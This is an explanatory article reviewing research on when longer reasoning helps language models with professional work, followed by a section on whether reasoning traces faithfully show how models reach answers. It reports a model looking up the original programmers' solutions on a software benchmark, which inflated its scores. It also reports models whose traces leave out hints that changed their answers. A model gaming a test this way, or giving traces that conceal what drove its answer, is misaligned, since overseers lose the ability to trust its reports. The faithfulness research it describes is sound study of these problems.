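Much junior professional work consists of reading documents and sorting what is in them. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, took 200 items from each of five datasets that specialists had labelled by hand. In one, the model decides whether a sentence about monetary policy points to tightening, easing or neither. In another, it picks which of seven functions a passage serves in a court decision. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the best of four standard models on each dataset:

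| Task | Best standard model | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between people, firms and figures in financial documents | 67.5% | 71.5% | 73.0% |
| Stance of monetary-policy sentences | 71.5% | 73.0% | 74.0% |
| Clause types in contracts | 86.5% | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| Function of passages in court decisions | 47.0% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| Parts of abstracts on COVID-19 | 79.5% | 82.0% | 84.5% |

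None of the ten differences from the best standard model was statistically significant. Tseng and colleagues also made ten comparisons with standard models prompted to reason step by step, and two of those differences were significant, both in Claude's favour.

This was a severe test for the reasoning models because they were compared with whichever of four competitors happened to do best on each dataset. They still won seven of the ten comparisons, tied one and lost two by half a point. With 200 items, even Claude's 5.5-point lead on the financial documents could be chance, but a small advantage explains the overall pattern better than no advantage does. The models also differ in much besides reasoning, so the study cannot show where such an advantage comes from.

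In a second experiment, Tseng and colleagues tested each of the four standard models with and without the words "Let's think step by step" in the prompt. Adding the words lowered every model's average accuracy, by between 0.4 and 1.7 points. The technique had worked very well on mathematical word problems in 2022, but it did not help these far more capable models with specialist labelling.

The picture is more complicated for contract review. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 102 commercial contracts and 41 kinds of clause that matter when buying a company, such as caps on liability. For each contract and clause type, a model had to copy out the relevant sentences or answer that there were none. The researchers measured performance with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model quotes text for a clause the contract doesn't contain or fails to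 quote the whole of a relevant clause. They also counted how often a model wrongly answered that there was no relevant clause.

| Model | F1, thinking off | F1, thinking on | Clauses wrongly reported absent, off | Clauses wrongly reported absent, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.411 | 0.075 | 21.1% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.530 | 0.540 | 24.8% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.473 | 0.387 | 17.4% | 11.7% |

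Liu and colleagues conclude that thinking reduces correctness, including in the 8B model, although their figures show a slight rise for that model. With thinking on, the F1 scores of two compressed versions of the same model, which need less memory, fell from 0.491 to 0.307 and from 0.475 to 0.187. This matters to law firms that run small models on their own computers to protect client confidentiality, because they are the most likely to use compressed ones.

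The last two columns of the table favour thinking. With it, every model was less likely to report that a clause was absent when it was there. The published scores imply that Qwen3-14B quoted about 39% of the relevant clauses in full without thinking and about 31% with it. Since it also reported fewer of these clauses as absent with thinking, more of its answers must have been incomplete or quoted the wrong passage. A supervising lawyer can often repair an incomplete quotation by opening the contract at that page, whereas a false "no related clause" gives the lawyer no reason to look. For someone checking a company before buying it, thinking might well be the better setting despite the lower score.

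Defenders of reasoning models reply that copying out a clause takes little reasoning, and that results from models this small are weak evidence about the best ones. Both points are fair, but the first implies that reasoning adds little to a task that law firms pay junior staff to do.

### When the model lacks the knowledge

Cancer documentation in Germany depends mostly on knowledge. German law requires hospitals to record tumours using standard codes, such as C34.2 for cancer of the middle lobe of the lung. A model may work out the broad category from what it knows about the disease, but it can't deduce the digit after the point without knowing the catalogue.

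Lenz, Ortiz Rosario and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding*, tested models on 2,024 short diagnoses from the university hospital in Mainz. Three Qwen3 models with an optional thinking mode gave the exact ICD code in 7% to 17% of their valid answers when it was off. Turning it on did not raise the share of exact codes and often lowered it, though slightly more answers had the right broad category.

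Training on public coding catalogues helped far more. Lenz and colleagues turned the catalogues into more than 500,000 questions and answers and trained the models on them. The same three Qwen3 models then gave the exact code in 43% to 49% of valid answers, without a thinking phase. This is the clearest support for the sceptics' claim that specialist knowledge can matter more than time to think.

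The time reasoning takes is a serious objection here. Thinking took 8 to 37 seconds per question on average, compared with less than a fifth of a second for a direct answer. At those speeds, the whole set of diagnoses would take 4 to 21 hours instead of a few minutes. Lenz and colleagues therefore ran the thinking mode on only a tenth of the data, so the comparison rests on about 200 diagnoses.

Some of the diagnoses were too vague for any model to code reliably. Two reviewers examined 100 diagnoses and, after discussing the hard cases with colleagues, concluded that only 70 contained enough information to determine the exact code. "Renal tumour of the right kidney", for example, fits three codes, depending on whether the tumour is malignant, benign or of uncertain behaviour. Human coders work this out from the rest of the patient's file, which the models did not have.

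Images pose a similar difficulty, because reasoning about a scan helps only if the model has read the scan correctly. *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Seed1.5-VL with thinking switched on and off. Seed1.5-VL is made by ByteDance, where several of the researchers work. The models answered questions about radiology images, identified medical concepts in them and wrote captions.

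| Task | Seed1.5-VL, off | Seed1.5-VL, on | Gemini 2.5 Flash, off | Gemini 2.5 Flash, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 75.9 | 76.0 | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| Open questions | 51.5 | 51.6 | 46.7 | 46.2 |
| Identifying concepts | 46.3 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 47.6 |
| Writing captions | 36.5 | 37.8 | 34.7 | 37.1 |

On the 1,192 yes-or-no questions, Seed's improvement amounts to about two more correct answers. On the open questions its response time rose from 0.8 to 10.5 seconds for practically no benefit. Both models gained most on captions, which Hong and colleagues regard as the most complex of the four tasks. This agrees with the idea that reasoning helps more as tasks get harder, but even there the gain was at most 2.4 points, and a language model did the scoring. (Its caption scores matched those of medical imaging professionals 70% of the time.)

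Thinking also made the answers less consistent. Hong and colleagues asked the models each yes-or-no question three times. Gemini gave the same answer all three times for 87% of the questions without thinking and 78% with it. Seed's figure fell by less than a point. A hospital would have to weigh Gemini's loss of consistency against an accuracy gain of 0.8 points.

### Security analysis

Security analysis is harder to dismiss as a task that needs little reasoning. An analyst who investigates a suspicious program has to connect events scattered through a long log and work out what the program was trying to do. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, tests this work with 609 multiple-choice questions. The researchers produced the logs by running real malicious software in a sealed environment. Another 588 questions draw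 on reports about attackers and their methods, and many require conclusions that the report does not state outright. A question can have several correct options, and a model gets credit only if it selects all of them and no others.

Models answered 23% to 34% of the malware questions correctly and 43% to 53% of those on the reports. Random guessing would score below 5% on either set. Deason and colleagues were surprised that reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did not outperform other models by as much as they had in coding and mathematics. Models scored 5 to 10 points higher when they received a report as text rather than as images of its pages.

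This evidence is weaker than it first appears because Deason and colleagues ran each model at its default settings and did not compare any model with its reasoning on and off. Differences in age and size between the models could therefore hide a benefit from reasoning or create the appearance of one. Finding no leap also doesn't rule out a gain of several points.

The researchers suspect that developers had not trained the models to reason about security, and that training on security data and examples of analysts' reasoning might produce the missing improvement. If so, the small gains of 2025 reflect what developers chose to train on, and they could grow. DeepSeek gave a similar reason for R1's modest progress in software engineering.

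### Whether the finding still holds for newer models

All six studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and several tested small ones. Those models are now well behind the best, and developers have had time to train their successors on a wider range of work. The two most relevant results from 2026 differ. Thinking barely helped Claude Opus 4.7 choose between two legal answers, but greater effort more than doubled GPT-6 Astra's strict pass rate on financial audits.

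The audit result seriously weakens the claim that reasoning adds only a few points to professional work in general. A strict pass mark magnifies small improvements, because correcting one last error turns a failed audit into a passed one, and this may explain part of the increase. But that correction matters to an accountant who needs the whole audit to be right. The sceptical case remains much better supported for work like the finance memos in ProfBench, where more reasoning raised GPT-5's score by less than three points and made two other models slightly worse.

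Repeating that experiment on the newest models would show whether their training has changed this. Outside researchers can no longer run it on some of them, because customers can change only the level of reasoning effort.

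## Which tasks gain from longer reasoning

Longer reasoning helped GPT-5 much more with chemistry than with finance. It greatly improved GPT-6 Astra's results on financial audits but did not help small models recall the codes for tumour diagnoses. If such differences follow a pattern, a firm could predict which tasks are worth the extra cost.

### Why checkable work might gain most

The usual explanation starts with how the models were trained. Reinforcement learning needs answers that a program can check, so the first reasoning models learned to test their results and backtrack after failures mainly on mathematics, code and logic.

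These habits should also help with other work that has a similar structure. A model can check whether an accountant's totals reconcile, but rereading its own advice to a client gives it no comparable test. Deciding which of nine risks belongs in the first paragraph takes tacit knowledge, which practitioners learn from experience and rarely write down. Training that never rewarded this kind of judgment would have improved it only by accident. If this account is right, the gains should be largest in work that resembles mathematics or code and smaller in work that relies on tacit knowledge.

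Another explanation is that when the steps of a task depend on one another, having room to write them down helps any model, however it was trained. Under both explanations, gains in mathematics should be large, so results there can't show which is right. The explanations differ on the effect of changing the training. If the reward used in training is the cause, a model that is rewarded for open-ended work should begin to gain from reasoning there too.

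### What reasoning training is worth in compute

About a year after o1 appeared, the research group Epoch AI estimated how much more computing power a standard model would have needed in training to match a reasoning model. It fitted a curve to the training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models, then read off the compute that corresponded to o1's score:

compute-equivalent gain = compute a standard model would need to match o1 ÷ compute that GPT-4o had

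On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, the result was about 9. Results for other model pairs and two mathematics benchmarks ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their standard counterparts, so the gain was large relative to the extra compute.

A comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking on and off, suggested that reasoning training and longer answers contributed about equally to the gain. If the total gain were tenfold, each would account for a factor of about three. But this split relies on a guess that the newer model was just the older one with reasoning training added, and Epoch AI calls all these estimates highly uncertain.

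The tenfold figure comes from mathematics and science, where the gains should be largest, so Epoch AI also compared the average scores of reasoning and standard models on every benchmark with suitable pairs of models. Reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, but scored more than five percentage points higher on most of the others. The benchmarks with little improvement included a test of creative fiction and GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken. Neither test resembles a mathematics problem, and stories are hard to grade automatically.

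There were exceptions. On AidanBench, which asks for creative answers to open questions, o1 and two versions of the small o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, a standard model with a reputation for good writing. A program can also check the answers in GeoBench, since every photograph has known coordinates. Epoch AI suspects that the checkable-answer explanation is broadly right but considers it a poor guide to any particular benchmark. It also points out that benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, so counting benchmarks may overstate how widely useful reasoning is at work.

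### Students of the same teacher

In *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) controlled for most of the differences that confound comparisons between reasoning and standard models. They had a Qwen3 model with a thinking mode answer the same prompts twice, once with reasoning and once without, which produced 1.6 million pairs of answers. They then trained small student models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate one kind of answer or the other. Students of the same size had the same starting point and saw the same questions.

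Student models that learned to reason were usually more accurate than those that learned to answer directly. On mathematics and open-ended general questions, reasoning students with 3 billion parameters matched or came close to direct-answer students with 14 billion. On general multiple-choice questions, the gains were small or inconsistent, and below 1.5 billion parameters the direct-answer students remained competitive.

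The general "open-ended" benchmarks in this experiment consisted of questions about a given passage and instructions such as keeping to a required format. These tasks have little in common with writing an investment memo, and their answers are mostly easy to check. The experiment therefore supports the claim that reasoning helps when a model has to produce an answer instead of choosing one, but it provides little evidence about professional judgment.

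The results from Boizard and colleagues also complicate the training explanation. Their student models learned only by imitating a teacher model, without reinforcement learning, yet reasoning still improved their mathematics a great deal. Rewards for checkable answers could have affected the students only through the teacher, whose habits those rewards had shaped. The researchers also trained some students on mathematics alone and tested them on general questions. Reasoning helped these students on multiple-choice questions only if they had at least 7 billion parameters, and on open-ended questions only at 14 billion. Habits learned from mathematics can therefore carry over to other material, at least in large enough models, and today's leading models are far larger than these students.

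The extra accuracy multiplied the cost of an answer by about 7 on open-ended tasks and by 10 to 15 on general multiple-choice ones. A developer could spend the same money on a larger direct-answer model. Boizard and colleagues compared the two options at equal compute in a revised version of the study, *Scale or Reason?* (2025). In most cases, the direct-answer students were at or near the best available trade-off between accuracy and cost. Reasoning students reached it only on open-ended tasks and only with at least 7 billion parameters.

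### Overthinking

Sentiment analysis, in which a model labels the feeling a text expresses, is a common office task and needs little deduction. In *Task Complexity Matters*, Huang and Wang (2026) tested it on film reviews with two labels, product reviews with five, and social media comments with 27 emotions. On film reviews, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 19.9 points lower than the standard model DeepSeek-V3 when the prompt contained no examples. With examples, both models scored 99.3%.

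They also switched thinking on and off in seven smaller models, which is a better test. Averaging their results gives these changes in the models' F1 scores:

| Labels | Change with thinking on, no examples | Change with thinking on, best number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| 5 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| 27 | +4.3 | +3.4 |

Thinking made almost no difference to the simplest task and clearly helped with the hardest. The checkable-answer explanation does not explain this difference well, because a program can check a label equally easily in all three tasks, and telling disappointment from sadness is a matter of judgment. The number of fine distinctions a task requires seems to explain it better.

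Huang and Wang read the models' outputs to see why thinking sometimes made their answers worse. Given a plainly favourable film review, a model would look for weaknesses, find a complaint about a subplot, and occasionally change its verdict to negative. Researchers call it overthinking when a model reasons for so long that its answer gets worse.

A little arithmetic shows why easy tasks run the greater risk. Suppose that, on reflection, a model corrects some of its wrong answers and spoils some of its right ones:

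new accuracy = old accuracy + (share wrong × fraction corrected) − (share right × fraction spoiled)

A model that reflects on its answers might correct 30% of its errors and spoil 2% of its right answers. At those rates, a model that starts at 40% accuracy rises to about 57%, while one that starts at 97% falls to about 96%, because it has few errors to correct and many right answers to spoil. The rates will vary with the task, but reflection has to be very reliable to help with a job that a model already does well.

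Boizard and colleagues found that longer answers were more often wrong, but that alone doesn't prove the models were overthinking. When they stopped their student models at a fixed length and counted unfinished answers as failures, accuracy fell substantially, so many of the long traces would have reached a right answer.

### Guessing what other people believe

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel, and negotiators, doctors and managers all depend on it. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared reasoning and standard models on three tests of it. HiToM has stories with nested beliefs, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks the key is, up to four levels deep. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of beliefs, emotions and intentions. The results for three of the model pairs were:

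| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 69.4% | 54.9% | 55.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% | 68.0% |
| ToMATO | 78.2% | 74.9% | 70.5% | 64.8% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| ToMBench | 76.3% | 80.1% | 67.4% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 77.5% |

The reasoning models scored higher than the standard models in every pairing on ToMBench, but lower in every pairing on ToMATO. GPT-4o also scored higher than o3 on ToMATO, though only by half a point. On HiToM, o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at low reasoning effort to 69.3% at high effort.

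Gong and colleagues conclude that prolonged reasoning hurts performance on complex social questions. On HiToM, however, the cause may be their limit on response length. They capped responses at 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters of English, wherever a model permitted it. R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, so many of those responses may have been cut off before reaching an answer. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, as one would expect if it had been running out of tokens. The cap could also explain o3's decline, because OpenAI counts hidden reasoning towards such limits.

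The losses on ToMATO are harder to dismiss because R1's answers there were less concentrated near the cap and o3's effort level made almost no difference. But they are mostly small, and ToMBench shows gains instead. Gong and colleagues found that R1 and Qwen3-8B did much better on HiToM without the answer options. They concluded from the traces that the models had been comparing the options with the story instead of working out who believed what. Reasoning likewise helps Boizard's students less on multiple-choice questions, and professional work seldom comes with options to choose from.

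### When logic and common sense disagree

Some mistakes seem to come more from training in mathematics than from reasoning for too long. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 short inferences and asked models whether each conclusion followed. In at least half of the ten inference patterns, textbook logic and common sense disagree. For example, in standard formal logic, "you must tell the truth" implies "you must tell the truth or lie", but hardly anyone would accept that as advice. Conversely, a guest who is told they may have cake or fruit will assume that cake is allowed, though this doesn't follow under the standard formal rules.

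Reasoning models were nearly perfect where logic and ordinary sense agreed. Where the two diverged, the models agreed with ordinary sense far less often and tended to follow the formal rule. Standard models told to think step by step often did better, including some built on the same base model as a reasoning model. Both kinds of model wrote out their reasoning, so the length of the trace is unlikely to be the main cause. Ozeki and colleagues suggest that the training is responsible, and their result is some of the better evidence that practice on formal problems affects how a model handles other questions.

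It is less clear how much this matters at work. A question about whether a conclusion follows can reasonably be taken as a question about logic. The reasoning models did worst on odd inferences that are unlikely to come up at work, such as concluding from "2 + 2 is not 5" that if it were 5, there would be a blue car outside. On these, they almost never agreed with everyday judgment. They did considerably better on the cake-or-fruit pattern, which does turn up in contracts and regulations. A more worrying result is that instructions only partly fixed the problem. When the researchers explicitly asked for everyday judgment, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models still followed the formal rule about as often as they followed everyday judgment.

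### What happens when the training changes

KMed-31B, a Korean medical model from November 2026, offers a more direct test of whether training causes the uneven gains. Its developers started with Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, which has a thinking mode, and trained thinking and non-thinking versions. For exam questions and diagnoses, they rewarded answers that matched a reference. For consultations with patients and doctors, which have no single right answer, another model graded the responses against rubrics.

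The advantage of thinking, in points, changed as follows:

| Test | Before medical training | After medical training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional (doctors' requests, graded by rubric) | 4.05 | 8.98 |
| HealthBench Hard (difficult health conversations, graded by rubric) | 0.85 | 9.61 |
| Average of four multiple-choice medical tests | 3.04 | 1.46 |

The thinking version's advantage more than doubled on open-ended consultations. It halved on the tests with checkable answers, because only the non-thinking version improved on them. These results support the suspicion of Deason and colleagues, who built the security benchmark, that the small gains of 2025 reflected developers' choices about training. They also support the expectation that reasoning will spread to professional work, and are evidence against treating "judgment" as a kind of task that reasoning can't help with.

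The comparison has weaknesses. The two versions were trained separately and no longer share the same weights. A model graded the test responses, much as one had during training, so both versions may have learned to write responses that such graders score highly. Longer answers also tend to satisfy more criteria. Adjusting for length cuts the non-thinking version's score on HealthBench Hard from 41.9 to 25.3, and the developers give no adjusted score for the thinking version.

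### Whether more effort keeps helping

More effort clearly helps when a problem has more steps than the model can handle at a lower setting. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used increasingly long puzzles about what is in front of or behind what. Going from no reasoning to low effort raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 20.6 points. On the longest puzzles, accuracy was 64.5% at low effort and 94.0% at high effort. But when the same puzzles were presented in an equivalent form, accuracy at high effort was only 65.0%.

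Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight models on competition mathematics, science questions and two sets of programming and command-line tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows a common pattern:

| Effort | AIME 2026 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | Terminal-Bench (command line) | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected (software) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 82.4% | 66.3% | 43.2% |
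| Low | 96.7% | 91.0% | 76.4% | 59.1% |
| Medium | 97.7% | 90.7% | 76.4% | 56.8% |
| High | 99.7% | 92.3% | 85.4% | 61.4% |
| Extra high | 99.7% | 93.1% | 82.0% | 59.1% |

Most of the benefit came from going from no reasoning to a little, though not in every case. Claude Sonnet 5's mathematics score fell from 79.7% with no reasoning to 72.3% at low effort, then rose to 97.3% at extra high effort.

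Sun and colleagues emphasise that models often fail at higher effort on tasks they had solved at lower effort. When Sol went from high to extra high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before. But each model had only one attempt per task at each setting, and chance alone produces many such reversals. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task at low effort and a 60% chance at high effort, it will succeed at low and fail at high 20% of the time (0.5 × 0.4). Sun and colleagues checked this on a separate set of software tasks, with four attempts at each setting. Reversals occurred about as often as chance would produce, so they don't show that extra effort made any particular task harder.

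Their cost figures are more reliable. On software tasks that Sol solved at every setting, the average price rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high. If someone waits for the result and their time is valued at the average American wage, the total cost at extra high is $4.62. Turning reasoning off sometimes cost more. Without reasoning, one set of such tasks took 21.5 calls per task to the small GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost more than four times as much.

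Higher effort also made Sol more likely to look up existing solutions. The original SWE-Bench Pro files contain the project's history, including the programmers' own solution to each problem. Sol read this solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra high. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at extra high fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, no better than at low effort. Some of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning therefore came from a more thorough search for the programmers' solution. A lawyer might welcome a model that finds earlier solutions, but the original scores were a poor measure of how well Sol could work without one.

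More effort can also fail because the model misreads what it sees or takes too long. *CaveBench* (2026) asks models to explain physical systems from images in six steps, all of which must be right. Going from low to high effort raised an OpenAI Sol model's score from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered a Gemini model's from 15.5% to 8.0%. Longer reasoning may lead a model to pick up more details, misinterpret some and build on the mistakes. *LOLPlay* (2026) tested models on a fast video game in real time. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 36 tasks at low effort and six at high effort, while its response time more than doubled. The difference in completed tasks could easily be luck, but slow answers are a handicap in a fast game, as they would be on a live call with a client.

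Professional assignments offer less evidence on the top settings. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA, in which models have access to the web and a command line. Judges compare the finished work in pairs, and the results become Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. In June 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, GPT-5.5 had a rating of 1,769 at extra-high effort and 1,755 at high. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 14 points means winning about 52% of direct comparisons:

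1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−14/400)) ≈ 0.52

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies 220 tasks with one attempt each for the current version, so a gap this small could be chance. Astra's 31-point rise on the financial audits was much larger, though that test covered a lower part of the effort range and had a strict pass mark.

Sun and colleagues also looked for a cheaper way to use high effort. Letting a model choose its own effort level from the task description worked no more reliably than choosing at random. Starting at the lowest level and retrying at the highest only if the result failed a check solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest level, for every model and benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, this raised Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17%. Part of the gain comes from having a second attempt. In the separate software tests,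 two attempts at extra-high effort solved 79.9% of tasks for $6.04 each, while a low-effort attempt followed by an extra-high one solved 76.8% for $3.80 each.

The method needs a reliable way to tell that the first attempt failed. Bookkeeping has built-in checks, because accounts must balance and totals must match the bank statement. A legal memo usually has no such check until a senior lawyer reads it, and an hour of that lawyer's time costs far more than the reasoning it would save.

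## Whether the visible reasoning shows how the answer was reached

A senior lawyer could review a model's memo much faster by reading its reasoning trace than by redoing the analysis, if the trace shows how the model reached its conclusions. Many researchers assume it does. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) surveyed a year of papers on systems that use written reasoning and found that 16 of the 42 on medical AI presented that reasoning as a way to understand the model.

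Suppose a model reads a patient's file and diagnoses a blood clot in the lung, and its trace mentions recent surgery, a swollen calf and a fast pulse. The model may make better diagnoses when it writes a trace first. The trace may also have caused this diagnosis, so that different text would have led to a different one. Neither would show that the trace is faithful, meaning that the surgery, the calf and the pulse are what led the model to diagnose a clot. If the model instead relied on a remark in the referral letter, and the trace leaves the remark out, the trace is unfaithful even if the diagnosis is right.

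Benchmark scores can show whether reasoning improves answers, but not whether the visible reasoning shows how the model reached them. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes how that reasoning can be unfaithful even when it improves answers. A model may settle on an answer from the prompt alone and then write a justification for it. Or it may need the extra text to work out the answer, even though the text does not describe how it does so.

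### Traces that help without making sense

An experiment with mazes shows that a trace can improve answers without describing anything relevant. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid. They solved each training maze with A*, a standard route-finding method that examines squares one at a time and logs each one. Some models learned from only the mazes and the finished paths. Others also learned to write the A* log before the path. For a third group, the researchers paired each maze with the log from a different maze.

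| Text before the path in training | Solved: same kind of maze | Solved: mazes with long corridors | Solved: cave-like maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| The correct log | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| A log from another maze | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

The models trained on shuffled logs never wrote a valid log before a correct path, yet they did about as well as the models trained on correct logs. When the training mazes were more open, they did much better, solving 89.1% of similar mazes, compared with 56.2% for the models trained on correct logs. When the researchers shuffled only some of the logs, accuracy fell and then recovered as the shuffled share grew. They conclude that the logs have to be consistent to help, but do not have to be correct.

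Valmeekam and colleagues then applied the kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1, which rewards right answers. One model's share of solved mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths that came after a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In another model, the share of correct paths with valid logs rose slightly, so this training does not always make the logs worse.

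These models had about 380 million parameters and were trained only on mazes. Large language models learn from text in which words have meaning, and when Wei and colleagues had one write dots instead of reasoning steps, its performance improved almost not at all. The maze experiment shows that a trace can help a model without describing how it reached its answer. It is only weak evidence that this is true of the traces of today's leading models, although the maze researchers got broadly similar results when they further trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

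Much of the same group makes a wider case in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025). They accept that the extra text helps the model, and object only to users treating it as an explanation. Models learned from human writing to produce phrases like "hmm" and "wait a minute". Writing "aha" only makes a model's input one token longer, without the change of mind that the word signals in a person. Any resemblance to a real explanation may therefore be accidental, and Kambhampati and colleagues expect it to fade as developers do more training that rewards only the answer.

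A model's later steps depend on what it has already written, so one more token or sentence can greatly change what follows. The point about "aha" is therefore weaker than it seems. Researchers can test whether a given sentence had such an effect.

### Planting a hint

The best-known test slips something into the prompt that ought to influence the answer, then looks for it in the trace. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions:

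1. Ask the question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the trace in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The result is a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = traces that acknowledge the hint ÷ answers that the hint changed

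If the hint changes a model's answers to 40 of 100 questions, and 10 of those 40 traces mention the hint, the disclosure rate is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. The rate excludes the other 60 questions because the hint didn't change those answers. It therefore doesn't measure how easily hints sway the model, and a model that follows almost every hint can still score 100% if its traces mention each hint that changed an answer.

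*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) made the test famous. According to Young, it found disclosure rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that didn't mention the hint tended to be longer than those that did, so a longer trace isn't necessarily more complete. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

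Young's own figures are higher. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 classified 69.7% of the traces as acknowledging reliance on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no strong link to model size. Young also graded the traces a second way, counting any trace with a telltale word such as "professor" as an acknowledgment and sending the rest to a panel of three other models.

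| Hint | Disclosure, Claude as judge | Disclosure, second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

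The gap in the professor row is probably the most useful finding here for a professional. It most likely arises because the traces nearly always mention the professor but often do not give the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. If a lawyer's prompt includes a partner's view, the trace could therefore mention that view, analyse the law, and reach the partner's conclusion apparently on the merits.

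These results depend too much on the grading to give any model a fixed faithfulness score. Young's main figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to blunter hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Whatever the exact percentages, all 12 models sometimes failed to mention a hint that had changed their answer.

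Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately for words related to the hint. Such words appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young suggests that models "systematically suppress" the information. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a short answer leaves out most of what a trace contains. Whatever the reason for the omission, a user who sees only the answer won't learn about the hint from it.

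Unfaithful traces also turn up without planted hints, which are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. A model might, for example, say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again when asked the reverse, and give a different plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be how the model reached its answer. Reasoning models contradicted themselves less often than standard models, but they still did so sometimes.

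### Cutting the trace short and altering a step

Hint tests can reveal an influence that the trace leaves out. To test whether the text in the trace affects the answer, researchers alter the trace. They may cut it off after, say, the fifth of twelve steps, add the words "The final result is", and see what the model answers. If the answer is the same as with the full trace, the last seven steps did not change the outcome. Researchers may also change a number in one step, from 14 to 17 for instance, and see whether the answer changes too.

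Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, combined the two methods to score every step of a trace. They measured how much altering a step changes the model's confidence in its original answer. They tested each step once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps also altered, because a step can look unnecessary just because an earlier one contains the same information.

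score = ½ × (size of the effect with earlier steps intact + size of the effect with earlier steps altered)

Suppose altering a step lowers the model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.50 to 0.20 when they are not. The step's score is the average of the two drops, ½ × (0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16, so the step clearly matters. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less.

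On a set of competition mathematics problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model from 2026, were decorative, meaning they did not matter to the answer. For Qwen3.6-35B the share was nearly 60%. When the researchers deleted the lower-scoring half of the steps from another large model's traces and had it answer again, its accuracy barely fell. Decorative steps were mixed in with the others throughout, and readers cannot tell them apart by eye.

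Some of the decorative steps were checks. In one example, the researchers changed the numbers in the earlier steps but kept a later passage that correctly rechecked the result. The model still gave the wrong answer. A sentence like "let me double-check this" therefore doesn't prove that a check affected the answer.

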